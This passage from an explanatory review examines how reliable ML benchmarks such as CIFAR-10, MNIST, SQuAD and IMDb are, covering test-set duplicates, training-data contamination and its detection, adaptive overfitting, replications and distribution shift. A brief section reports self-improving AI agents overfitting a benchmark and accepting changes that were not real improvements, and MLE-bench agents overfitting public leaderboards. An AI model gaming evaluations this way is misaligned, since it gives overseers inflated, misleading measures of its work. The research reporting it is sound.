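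Even 0.41 points probably overstates the effect of memorisation, because the replacement pictures seem harder than the rest of the test set. ResNet-110 made 51 more mistakes on ciFAIR-10, all of which must be among the roughly 325 replacements. Its error rate on those pictures was therefore about 16%, nearly three times its rate on the rest. If the replacements had been as easy as the other pictures, its overall error rate would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

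Other researchers have found more duplicates. Recht and colleagues mentioned a figure of 8% in passing. For *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of small networks on random halves of the training set and estimated how much each training picture affected the result on each test picture. They showed annotators every test picture with the ten training pictures that most improved its result. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the annotators said at least one of the ten showed the same scene. Showing the same scene is a looser standard than being a copy of the same photograph, and the search was more thorough, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

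ciFAIR-10 keeps CIFAR-10's training set, so anyone with a trained CIFAR-10 model can score it on the new test set without retraining. It is simpler to drop the listed duplicates and score the model on the remaining pictures, which also avoids the unusually hard replacements and any further use of the withdrawn Tiny Images. The nearest-neighbour method can also find test pictures in a larger collection used for pretraining, if that collection is available.

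### What a language model may have read

Language models train on text from much of the web, which can include the test sets. This is called contamination. For text benchmarks, it matters whether the training data contains only the test input or the input together with its answer, a distinction Li (2023) makes in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*.

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so nearly every large language model has probably been trained on many of them. That gives the model some background knowledge, but the test includes the passage anyway. A model trained on a SQuAD question and its answer has a bigger advantage, since it can repeat the answer without using the passage. This risk applies to the public development set, not to the secret test set.

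IMDb's reviews come from a public website that shows each reviewer's star rating beside the text, so a web crawl can collect both the input and the answer from the same page.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, three times for each condition, to measure how leaked SQuAD material affects scores. With no SQuAD material in the training data, the average F1 was 9.07. Adding the passages raised it to 9.78, and adding the questions and answers as well raised it to 11.45. When the leaked material was repeated, scores rose until it had appeared about ten times and then fell, sometimes below the score of the uncontaminated model.

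These models were very weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better ones. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much larger effect for models that also had ordinary training on SQuAD questions after pretraining. Their exact match score was 41.8 without contamination and 53.7 when the pretraining data contained the test examples word for word. It was 48.1 when the test examples were in a different format and 52.7 when they had noise added. Removing only exact copies from the training data would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

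There is less evidence for IMDb. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on SST-2, a dataset of short extracts from film reviews, but every model scored between 48% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results are weak evidence of how much a capable model would gain from having been trained on IMDb's reviews and ratings.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is available, the most direct check is to search it for the test examples. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers had meant to remove all overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

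The search of GPT-3's training data flagged more than 90% of SQuAD 2.0. Every match the researchers inspected by hand was a passage without its questions and answers. The 90% figure therefore shows that GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia text, but it is not evidence that the training data included the answers.

The GPT-3 researchers also compared the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the examples not flagged for possible contamination. A lower score on the unflagged examples suggests that contamination helped, but those examples may just be harder. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored three points lower on them. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the unflagged examples were harder. So few SQuAD examples were unflagged that the comparison was hardly possible.

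Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text. They cut each test entry into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, forming a set S, and calculated the share that appeared at least once in the text:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces in } S \text{ found in the text}}{|S|}$$

An entry counted as "dirty" if η was at least 80%. For a sample of 1,000 SQuAD entries, the share of dirty entries varied widely between collections.

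| Collection | Dirty SQuAD entries |
|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% |
| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 40.1% |
| Web crawl, early 2025 | 2.7% |
| The next web crawl in 2025 | 33.0% |

For reading tests such as SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages and not the questions, so the 40% in their abstract is not evidence that 40% of SQuAD's answers have leaked. The low figures can be just as misleading. The Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia, so 2.8% is implausibly low as a measure of how many SQuAD passages it contains. The search needs exact matches, including capitals, so small changes in wording or formatting can make it miss a passage. GPT-3's rule needed only one matching run of 13 words. This difference is part of the reason the two methods gave nearly opposite results for SQuAD.

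Neither method reliably finds rewordings. *DVD* (2026) trained models on reworded test items, with no exact copies, and the models still scored much higher on the original items. Widely used detectors performed poorly on these models.

An evaluator with access to the training data should search for the questions and answers as well as the passages, and report the results for each separately. Xu and colleagues offer a public search page and a bulletin of contamination rates, and anyone can submit a benchmark to the bulletin. Their study covered 24 benchmarks but not IMDb, so someone who wants to use IMDb could start by searching for a few dozen distinctive sentences from its reviews. If a sentence matches, they should check whether the surrounding page also includes the rating.

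### Testing a model whose training data is secret

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One sign is that the model finds a text unusually easy to predict. Li measures this with the average surprise per token, where q is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

$$P = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(d_i \mid d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1})$$

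A low value alone doesn't prove that a model trained on a text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Li therefore compared the values for SQuAD 2.0's passages with those for two sets of Wikipedia articles: ones the model had probably trained on and ones written after its release. For GPT-3 and the larger LLaMA models, the values for the SQuAD passages were closer to those for the older articles. Li tested only passages because there were no comparable new questions and answers, so the result again points to knowledge of Wikipedia rather than of SQuAD's questions and answers. The new articles may also be harder to predict because they cover less familiar subjects.

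More recent methods work better, at least on models with published training data. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model to predict the next token in a document, first without help and then after showing it passages from three similar documents. Extra context usually helps with unfamiliar text. With memorised text it tends to get in the way of predictions that were already right. If u_j is 1 when the model predicts token j correctly without context and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the same with context, the measure is

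$$\Delta = \sum_{j}(c_j - u_j)$$

A negative value suggests that the model was trained on the text. The method needs only the model's answers, while the others in the table also need its probabilities. Lau and colleagues compared the methods on 11 models. An AUC of 0.5 means that a method separates training datasets from unseen ones no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | AUC | Seen datasets detected with 5% false alarms |
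|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K%, which uses only the most surprising tokens | 0.599 | 13.4% |
| Surprise adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.759 | 14.7% |
| CoDeC, which measures the effect of context on probabilities | 0.961 | 69.8% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 89.3% |

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of the separation may come from differences between old and new text. The method worked much less well on five commercial models. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between datasets they had probably seen and new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 replied as chat assistants in 93% of cases instead of continuing the text, which made the test unreliable. A very capable model also predicts most ordinary text correctly without help, so the context has little effect. Lau and colleagues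 conclude that a model's answers alone can't prove that its developers used particular data.

It is unclear how much a chatbot's later training hides the evidence. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which training on human feedback erased the usual probability signals. Lau and colleagues found that their own signal mostly survived later training in the open models they tested.

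Other detectors hide part of a test item and check whether the model can restore it, according to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026). On SQuAD, an evaluator could ask the questions without their passages. Right answers would not prove contamination, since a model may have learned who won Super Bowl 50 from other text. The evidence would be stronger if the model reproduced an odd choice of words from the reference answer, or gave the planted wrong answer to the treaty question.

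A more useful approach is to measure how much contamination could be raising a model's score. For SQuAD, an evaluator can write new questions about the existing passages and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher score on the old one suggests that the model has memorised answers, because the passages are the same. The evaluator can also change a date or name in a passage and check whether the model still gives the original answer, which would show that it is relying on memory. For IMDb, the evaluator can collect reviews written after the model's training ended and label them by the same star rule, with the same limit of 30 per film.

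If none of these checks is possible, the evaluator should say that contamination is unknown. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" only as the result of a particular method with a particular level of access. For a commercial chatbot with secret training data, that means naming the detector, the date and the model version, and not calling the benchmark clean.

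## Whether years of reuse have spoiled the test sets

Thousands of papers report scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and many researchers looked at such scores when deciding what to try next. A model chosen this way may score higher on those pictures than it would on new ones, because it happens to suit their quirks. This effect is called adaptive overfitting.

### Why researchers expected the worst

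The argument for expecting a lot of adaptive overfitting has four premises.

1. A test score is an unbiased estimate only if the builder chose the model without looking at the test set.
2. Researchers do look. They tune settings on the test set, and they build on published designs that became popular because they scored well on it.
3. Scores on a fixed test set differ partly by luck, so anyone who keeps the highest scorer also keeps some luck.
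4. The luck can build up, because each round of choices starts from the winners of the last.

The fourth premise turns a small problem into a large one. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the standard results for k models and n test examples. Leaving out constant factors, the largest gap between test error and population error can reach

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \ \text{ for models fixed in advance,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \ \text{ for models chosen adaptively.}$$

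With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the first expression is about 2.6 percentage points and the second about 32.

The best of the thousand coin-tossing models in the earlier example would reach only about 51% on IMDb's test set. But if a researcher reversed the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then had all thousand vote on each review, the vote would score about 56%. It would be right only half the time on new reviews. Researchers don't use coin-tossing models, but they often combine the models that scored best on a test set.

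If selection had greatly inflated scores, later models should gain less and less on fresh data, because they come after more rounds of selection. A plot of scores on fresh data against scores on the original test set would flatten at the top.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

Checking this prediction takes new test examples, but a model can do worse on new examples for reasons unrelated to reuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate the possible causes. If R̂ and R are again a model's test error and population error, and R̂′ and R′ are the same quantities for the new test set, then

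$$\hat{R}' - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R - \hat{R})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R' - R)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}' - R')}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity term is the amount by which the score on the old test set overstates the model's accuracy. The distribution term is the effect of any systematic difference between the two sources, such as stricter labellers. The sampling term is the effect of chance on which new examples the researchers drew, and an ordinary confidence interval gives its likely size.

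Only the left side is measurable, so one model's results can't separate the effects of adaptivity and distribution. Results for many models can help, because adaptivity should cause a larger drop in score for newer models.

### Two thousand new CIFAR-10 pictures

For their 2018 replication, Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could. One researcher took the role of the student labellers, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each search term and picking similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed unclear pictures. The team then sampled about 2,000 with the same mix of search terms as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates of any existing picture. They ran no models until the set was finished.

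All 30 models did worse on the new pictures, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{old accuracy} - 65.5$$

On this line, models that scored 93% and 97% on the old set would score about 85.2% and 91.6% on the new one, so a 4-point lead grows to about 6.5 points. No model moved more than four places in the ranking. When Recht and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with newer models, the slope was 1.69, and AutoAugment came first on both sets.

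This is the opposite of what adaptive overfitting predicts. But the slope partly depends on measuring in percentage points. A Shake-Shake model, one of the better networks, made three times as many errors per picture on the new set as on the original, while AlexNet, a much older design, made only 1.7 times as many. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the newer models had overfitted.

A simple model in the 2019 paper helps to settle which comparison is fair. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

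$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new pictures are harder by the same amount for every classifier, and equally varied, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - d$$

with one value of d for all of them. Setting d to 0.47, the value that fits ResNet-110, gives the predictions in the last column.

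| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted with d = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| AlexNet, with altered copies of training pictures | 88.5% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| Random features, not a deep network | 83.3% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 67.2% |

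A single increase in difficulty accounts for all seven results to within two points, without an extra penalty for the newest models. It also explains why the slope is greater than 1, so the slope isn't evidence that newer models cope especially well with change. Recht and colleagues offer this model of difficulty only to illustrate how a straight line could arise.

### Objections to the CIFAR-10 result

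Reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the line straight. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require new pictures from exactly the same source.

Their own cross-validation comes close to such a test, because the held-out fifths of the training set have the same distribution as the official test set. If years of selection had fitted a design to the official test pictures, it should do worse on the held-out ones, but all three networks did about as well on both. The check is imperfect because many builders take their validation pictures from the training set, so those pictures have influenced choices too. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reuse has inflated the test scores by several points.

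In controlled experiments, tuning on the test set also had too small an effect to explain the drop in accuracy. For CIFAR-10, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* compared choosing the best of 30 settings on the test set with choosing it on a validation set, for eight kinds of network. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. On Recht and colleagues' new pictures, the networks chosen by the two methods did equally well, as one would expect if the gain was luck. Many rounds of tuning could add up to more than 0.18 points, but the drop is 4 to 15 points.

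Several other explanations also account for too little of the drop in accuracy. Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of only about ±1.2 points for the new set. Near-duplicates in the old test set account for less than a point. If 8% of the pictures are duplicates and a model with 93% accuracy gets them all right, it is still right on 92.4% of the others. Retuning VGG, a standard network, for the new pictures raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

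That leaves the distribution term, and the new pictures do seem to be harder for networks, though not for people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of pictures in each set that models most often got wrong, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. Networks trained to tell old test pictures from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding half of the new pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to between 85.1% and 85.4%. These experiments were small, and adding about 1,000 pictures to 50,000 could hardly have changed much. Nobody has identified what makes the new pictures harder.

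ImageNet provides better evidence that small choices in building a test set can have large effects. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate pictures. They varied only how they used each picture's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who accepted it as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one new set than on the original, and 2.1 points higher on another.

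The set with the large drop was the one meant to match the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in how it was matched, which they explain with an example about coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. If someone tosses each fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, the kept coins have the same record as the trick coins but are still fair.

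The same thing happened with the pictures. Only about ten workers judged each one, so some candidates got a high selection frequency by luck, and the researchers matched them with original pictures whose frequency really was high. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

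That correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where one researcher picked the pictures and another reviewed them. A related bias is possible there, because the pictures left in Tiny Images may include some that the original students rejected. Recht and colleagues kept the new set small to limit this risk, and "alley cat" was the only search term for which they had to examine every remaining picture. A biased replication adds to the distribution term, so adaptive overfitting explains less of the drop. The objection is a bigger problem for the paper's other conclusion, that small natural changes in the data easily reduce the accuracy of image classifiers.

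### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a better-controlled test because the 50,000 digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered come from the same pool of 60,000 as the official test set, so nobody had to make new decisions about which images were good enough. The table gives error rates for models trained on the official training set.

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
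| K-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine, an older kind of classifier | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The ranking is almost the same on both sets. Only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 change places, and the gap between them is four images on the official set and ten on the recovered one. The value of k that worked best for k-nearest neighbours on the official set also worked best on the recovered one.

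Every model had a higher error rate on the recovered digits, though. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" is real but far less severe than people had feared. Even this may overstate the effect of reuse. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 were designed for photographs, so decades of MNIST experiments can have had little influence on them, yet their error rates rose by 43% and 24%, compared with 32% for LeNet-5.

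The official 10,000 digits may be a little easier than the rest. The agreement among seven models is weak evidence against this, because all seven were tested on the same two sets. For LeNet-5, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the digits were independent, but they aren't quite, because 48 employees wrote half of the official set. If those 48 people wrote more neatly than their colleagues, every model would do better on the official digits, however often researchers had used them.

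### A second Wikipedia test for SQuAD

SQuAD's test set is secret, but people who submit models see their scores and can adjust their next submission. Miller and colleagues built a new test set from 48 articles on the same list that SQuAD's creators had used, taking the text as it stood around June 2016. They hired crowdworkers with the same instructions and interface, at the same pay adjusted for inflation, and collected 7,938 questions. They then ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard exactly as submitted.

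The scores changed by 1.5 F1 points on average, and by less than 2.7 for 95% of the models. The new scores plotted against the old ones again follow a straight line, but with a slope of 0.92. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, an early model, fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. The best models' lead over weaker ones was therefore slightly smaller on the new questions, which is the direction expected from adaptive overfitting.

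Miller and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence that reuse had spoiled the old test set. If progress on new questions had stalled, the line would bend at the top, and it doesn't. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. Their average F1 fell from 95.1 on the old set to 92.4 on the new one, about the same loss as XLNet's. Years of leaderboard competition can't have fitted human readers to the old test set, so the new questions are probably harder or have less consistent reference answers.

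The study also showed, by accident, that comparing a model's scores on two datasets can expose a badly inflated score. When the researchers plotted scores on the public development set against scores on the secret test set, nearly all the models lay close to a line. Three had development scores too high to fit the line, and their builders had trained them on the development set.

### The missing test for IMDb

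No comparable replication of IMDb seems to exist. Miller and colleagues' list of earlier replications covers MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle competitions. The two famous IMDb records that later did not hold up failed because of errors in the experiments, so they provide little evidence about the effects of reuse.

A researcher could roughly test whether reuse has spoiled IMDb's test set without collecting new reviews. The training and test sets are the same size and share no films, so the researcher could swap them, training published methods with their published settings on the test reviews and scoring them on the training reviews. If selection has fitted these methods to the official test set, they should score lower after the swap. The result would be easiest to interpret for methods whose builders had not used training reviews for validation.

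### What happens in competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, regularly produces the data for such a test. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a typical competition has a public leaderboard, which shows competitors their scores throughout, and a private one, which stays hidden until the end. The organisers usually split one pool of test data between the two, so the distribution term should be close to zero.

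In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private leaderboards of over 100 Kaggle competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public scores predicted the private rankings remarkably well, even with thousands of teams competing, and calls the result deeply surprising. But a competition lasts only months, so Kaggle offers less evidence about the effects of decades of reuse.

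There are exceptions, especially near the top of the rankings. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which drew almost 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results had a sharp peak on the public data that was absent from the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, also found some overfitting to public leaderboards and compared its agents with the private ones.

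### Why reuse does so little harm

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed one explanation in *The Ladder* (2015). The Ladder is a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old record. Competitors learn very little from failed attempts, so they can't combine thousands of small hints as in the coin-tossing example. Blum and Hardt tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. They suggest that researchers already behave somewhat like the Ladder, because they build on clear improvements and ignore the rest.

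This describes publishing better than tuning, because researchers working on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDb can see the score of every failed run on their own computers. The Ladder also has limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines leaderboards that report several criteria at once. On these leaderboards, a submission can set a record on some new combination of criteria, so the leaderboard can leak information in every round even if it announces only improvements. The paper presents an attack that used this leak to make the wrong model come first.

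Mania and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models make similar mistakes. If two models have error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and make their mistakes independently, they will be both right or both wrong on a share of examples equal to

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

For 66 ImageNet models, this formula gives an average agreement of 62%, but the actual average was 85%. On CIFAR-10, 20 networks from an automatic search averaged 96.8% accuracy. They agreed in this sense on 97.5% of pictures, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent. A set of pictures that happens to suit one of these networks will also suit the others, so trying all 20 gives a researcher far fewer than 20 separate chances of scoring well by luck.

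When models are similar, researchers can safely test more of them, at least four times as many on ImageNet and about ten times as many for the CIFAR-10 networks. These figures are for models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for adaptive choices, but it helps only if all the models a researcher might have tried are sufficiently alike.

A related idea is that researchers choose from a fairly short list of models. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a way to make this precise, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes. They count the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. At most 2ᵇ models can be described in b bits, and the milder formula for models fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. A standard network with a few changed settings takes few bits to describe,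 even if it has millions of parameters.

The number of classes may also matter, as Vitaly Feldman and colleagues argued in 2019. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten, so each score reveals less about the labels. This would protect MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than IMDb, with its two classes. SQuAD should be safer still, since an answer can be almost any piece of the passage. The argument mainly concerns deliberate attempts to extract the labels, and its relevance to ordinary tuning is less clear.

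Two simpler facts help to explain why rankings in particular survive. Researchers compare models on the same examples, so luck that favours both cancels out. And for most of these datasets' history, the real differences between models were much larger than the luck. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from about 80% to over 98%, while the luck from tuning is probably a few tenths of a point. This second fact protects rankings less as the leading models' scores get closer. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* gives its CIFAR-10 ranking little weight because the networks were so far apart that tuning could hardly have changed their order.

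The explanations can be true together, and the replications give little evidence for one over another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is still unclear why heavily reused benchmarks give reliable rankings. Researchers there built ImageNot, a dataset with as many pictures and classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, and popular network designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. Luck on ImageNet's particular test pictures could not have produced that agreement.

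### Reuse by automated agents

Most of this evidence concerns reuse by people, who try a limited number of ideas and often choose them for reasons other than the last score. AI agents that improve their own methods can run many more trials and use each result to plan the next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* tested several procedures for deciding which changes such an agent should keep. Some overfitted the benchmark badly. Even with 10,000 test examples, as many as in MNIST or CIFAR-10, one procedure accepted 71 changes that were not real improvements. With a procedure designed to allow for reuse, measured and true performance were almost the same. Anyone who lets an agent tune a model on one of the four datasets should therefore not give it access to the official test set until the search is over.

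## What a high score says about ability

An F1 of 95 on SQuAD describes a model's performance on 9,533 questions about 46 Wikipedia articles. People who quote such a score usually want to claim something broader, for example that the model understands what it reads, but that claim needs assumptions that the score alone can't support.

### The step from a score to an ability

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so they count right answers and argue that the count reflects intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures.

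Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to benchmarks. On their account, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the dataset, so "Is SQuAD valid?" has no answer until someone adds what for. They write the inference as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M is the measured score, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. To get from "scores 95 on SQuAD" to "understands what it reads", A has to contain at least these:

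- The model would score about as well on new questions of the same kind about Wikipedia (internal validity).
- It would also do about as well on other kinds of text (external validity).
- It finds its answers by working out what the question and the passage mean, and not through a shortcut, a pattern that happens to predict the right answer in this dataset.
- SQuAD's questions cover what people mean by understanding a text (content validity).
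- 95 is a high score by the standard of people who do understand the text.

Freiesleben and Zezulka propose stating the claim exactly, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each one, and cutting the claim down to what the evidence supports. A modest claim needs fewer assumptions. For example, someone choosing between two programs that look up facts in Wikipedia only needs the scores to hold for new Wikipedia questions. They largely do, since models lost 1.5 F1 points on average when researchers repeated SQuAD's procedure on other articles.

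### The same kind of questions about other texts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Miller and colleagues measured its effect on SQuAD models by changing the source of the passages and keeping almost everything else the same. The new passages were similar in length but came from newspaper articles, forum posts and product reviews. The researchers tested the same models and the same human readers (themselves) as in the new Wikipedia test.

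| Source of the passages | Questions | Average loss, models (F1) | Loss, people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 797 *New York Times* articles from 2015 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| 1,969 Reddit posts from January 2016 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,909 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

One newspaper passage mentions that Robert F. Kennedy was the seventh of nine children and had 11 of his own. A crowdworker asked how many kids Kennedy had. The passage contains the answer, 11, but also two other numbers about his family.

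The averages include many old and weak models. The better ones lost less, though still several times as much as people did.

| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

On average, each extra F1 point on SQuAD went with 1.36 extra points on the Amazon questions, and a model's rank on SQuAD was a good guide to its rank on Amazon. Its SQuAD score was a poor guide to how many of the Amazon questions it would get right, since XLNet scored 95 on SQuAD but did much worse on the reviews.

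XLNet also had a strange result on the newspaper questions, where it lost nearly 10 F1 points but 40 points of exact match. This suggests that many of its answers were in the right place but had the wrong boundaries. Miller and colleagues tried standardising unusual characters and punctuation, but that didn't help. A close relative, XLNet-123, didn't have this problem, so two models with almost the same SQuAD score can behave very differently on newspaper text.

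People's scores fell only slightly on the new questions, which is evidence against the models' losses being due to harder questions, since vague questions or careless reference answers would have hurt people too. The researchers labelled 192 questions from each source by the reasoning they required. About 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon ones needed some knowledge of the world to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8% for SQuAD. But when the researchers used these shares to predict the models' new scores, they could explain almost none of the loss. The mix of answer types and the grammar of the questions explained little more.

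Broader training helped in some cases. A model called Delphi, trained on six question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon questions. But many other models with the same extra training gained little or nothing, and all of them still scored lower than people did.

These results are for models built between 2016 and 2020. Current language models learn from much more text, including forum posts and reviews, so their scores probably drop less, but the 2020 figures don't show how much they drop. An evaluator can measure this with the new test sets, which Miller and colleagues published. The answers have been on the web for years, though, so a small drop could be partly due to contamination.

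### Corrupted images

For images, the usual experiment is to damage the pictures in the official test set. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test pictures with 15 main kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer made a similar set of digits, MNIST-C, with 15 changes that include blur, slanting and stray lines. The labels stay the same because the damage doesn't change what a picture shows. The network is trained only on the ordinary training pictures, which don't have this damage.

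Networks that make few mistakes on clean pictures can make many on damaged ones. A Wide ResNet trained in the ordinary way got about 4% or 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, but about 27% of those in CIFAR-10-C, which have damage such as fog or blur. A training method called AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training picture, reduced the error on damaged pictures to about 11%, although its designers left out alterations that resembled the test damage. By 2021 the best networks classified more than 90% of the damaged pictures correctly. But clean accuracy doesn't show which networks can cope with damage, because two networks with the same score on the official test set can differ by more than ten points on the damaged one.

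Training against one kind of disturbance doesn't guarantee protection from another. Mu and Gilmer tested several networks trained to withstand deliberate attacks, in which someone calculates the tiny change most likely to fool the network. Some did worse on MNIST-C than an ordinary network.

### Models that see only half of the input

A reading test should require both the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this by making one of the two useless and training a model on what was left. For the passage-only version, they gave each passage a random question and kept the original answer. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the answers to all the relevant questions among them, so the model could still select one.

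| What QANet, a strong model of 2018, could use | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Passage only | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Models do much worse on SQuAD when they see only the passage or only the question, but this was not true of other reading tests of the time. A model that saw only the passage was right more than half of the time on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. On the part of the Children's Book Test where the reader has to supply a missing verb, a model that saw only the question scored 55.7%, while the same model scored 52.5% when it also had the whole story.

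The question-only result may no longer hold, because it came from QANet, which had learned almost nothing from outside SQuAD. A current language model has learned a great deal from Wikipedia and can answer many of SQuAD's questions without the passage. If such a model scored high on the questions alone, its ordinary SQuAD score would partly measure what it had already learned.

Passing this check also doesn't prove that a model understands what it reads. A model can use both the question and the passage and still only look for a name or date near words from the question. Jia and Liang (2017) tested for this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*.

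### Misleading sentences

Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each passage. It resembled the question but didn't answer it, so the right answer stayed the same. They made the sentences in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the important words of the question to related words or opposites. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
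2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the right one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
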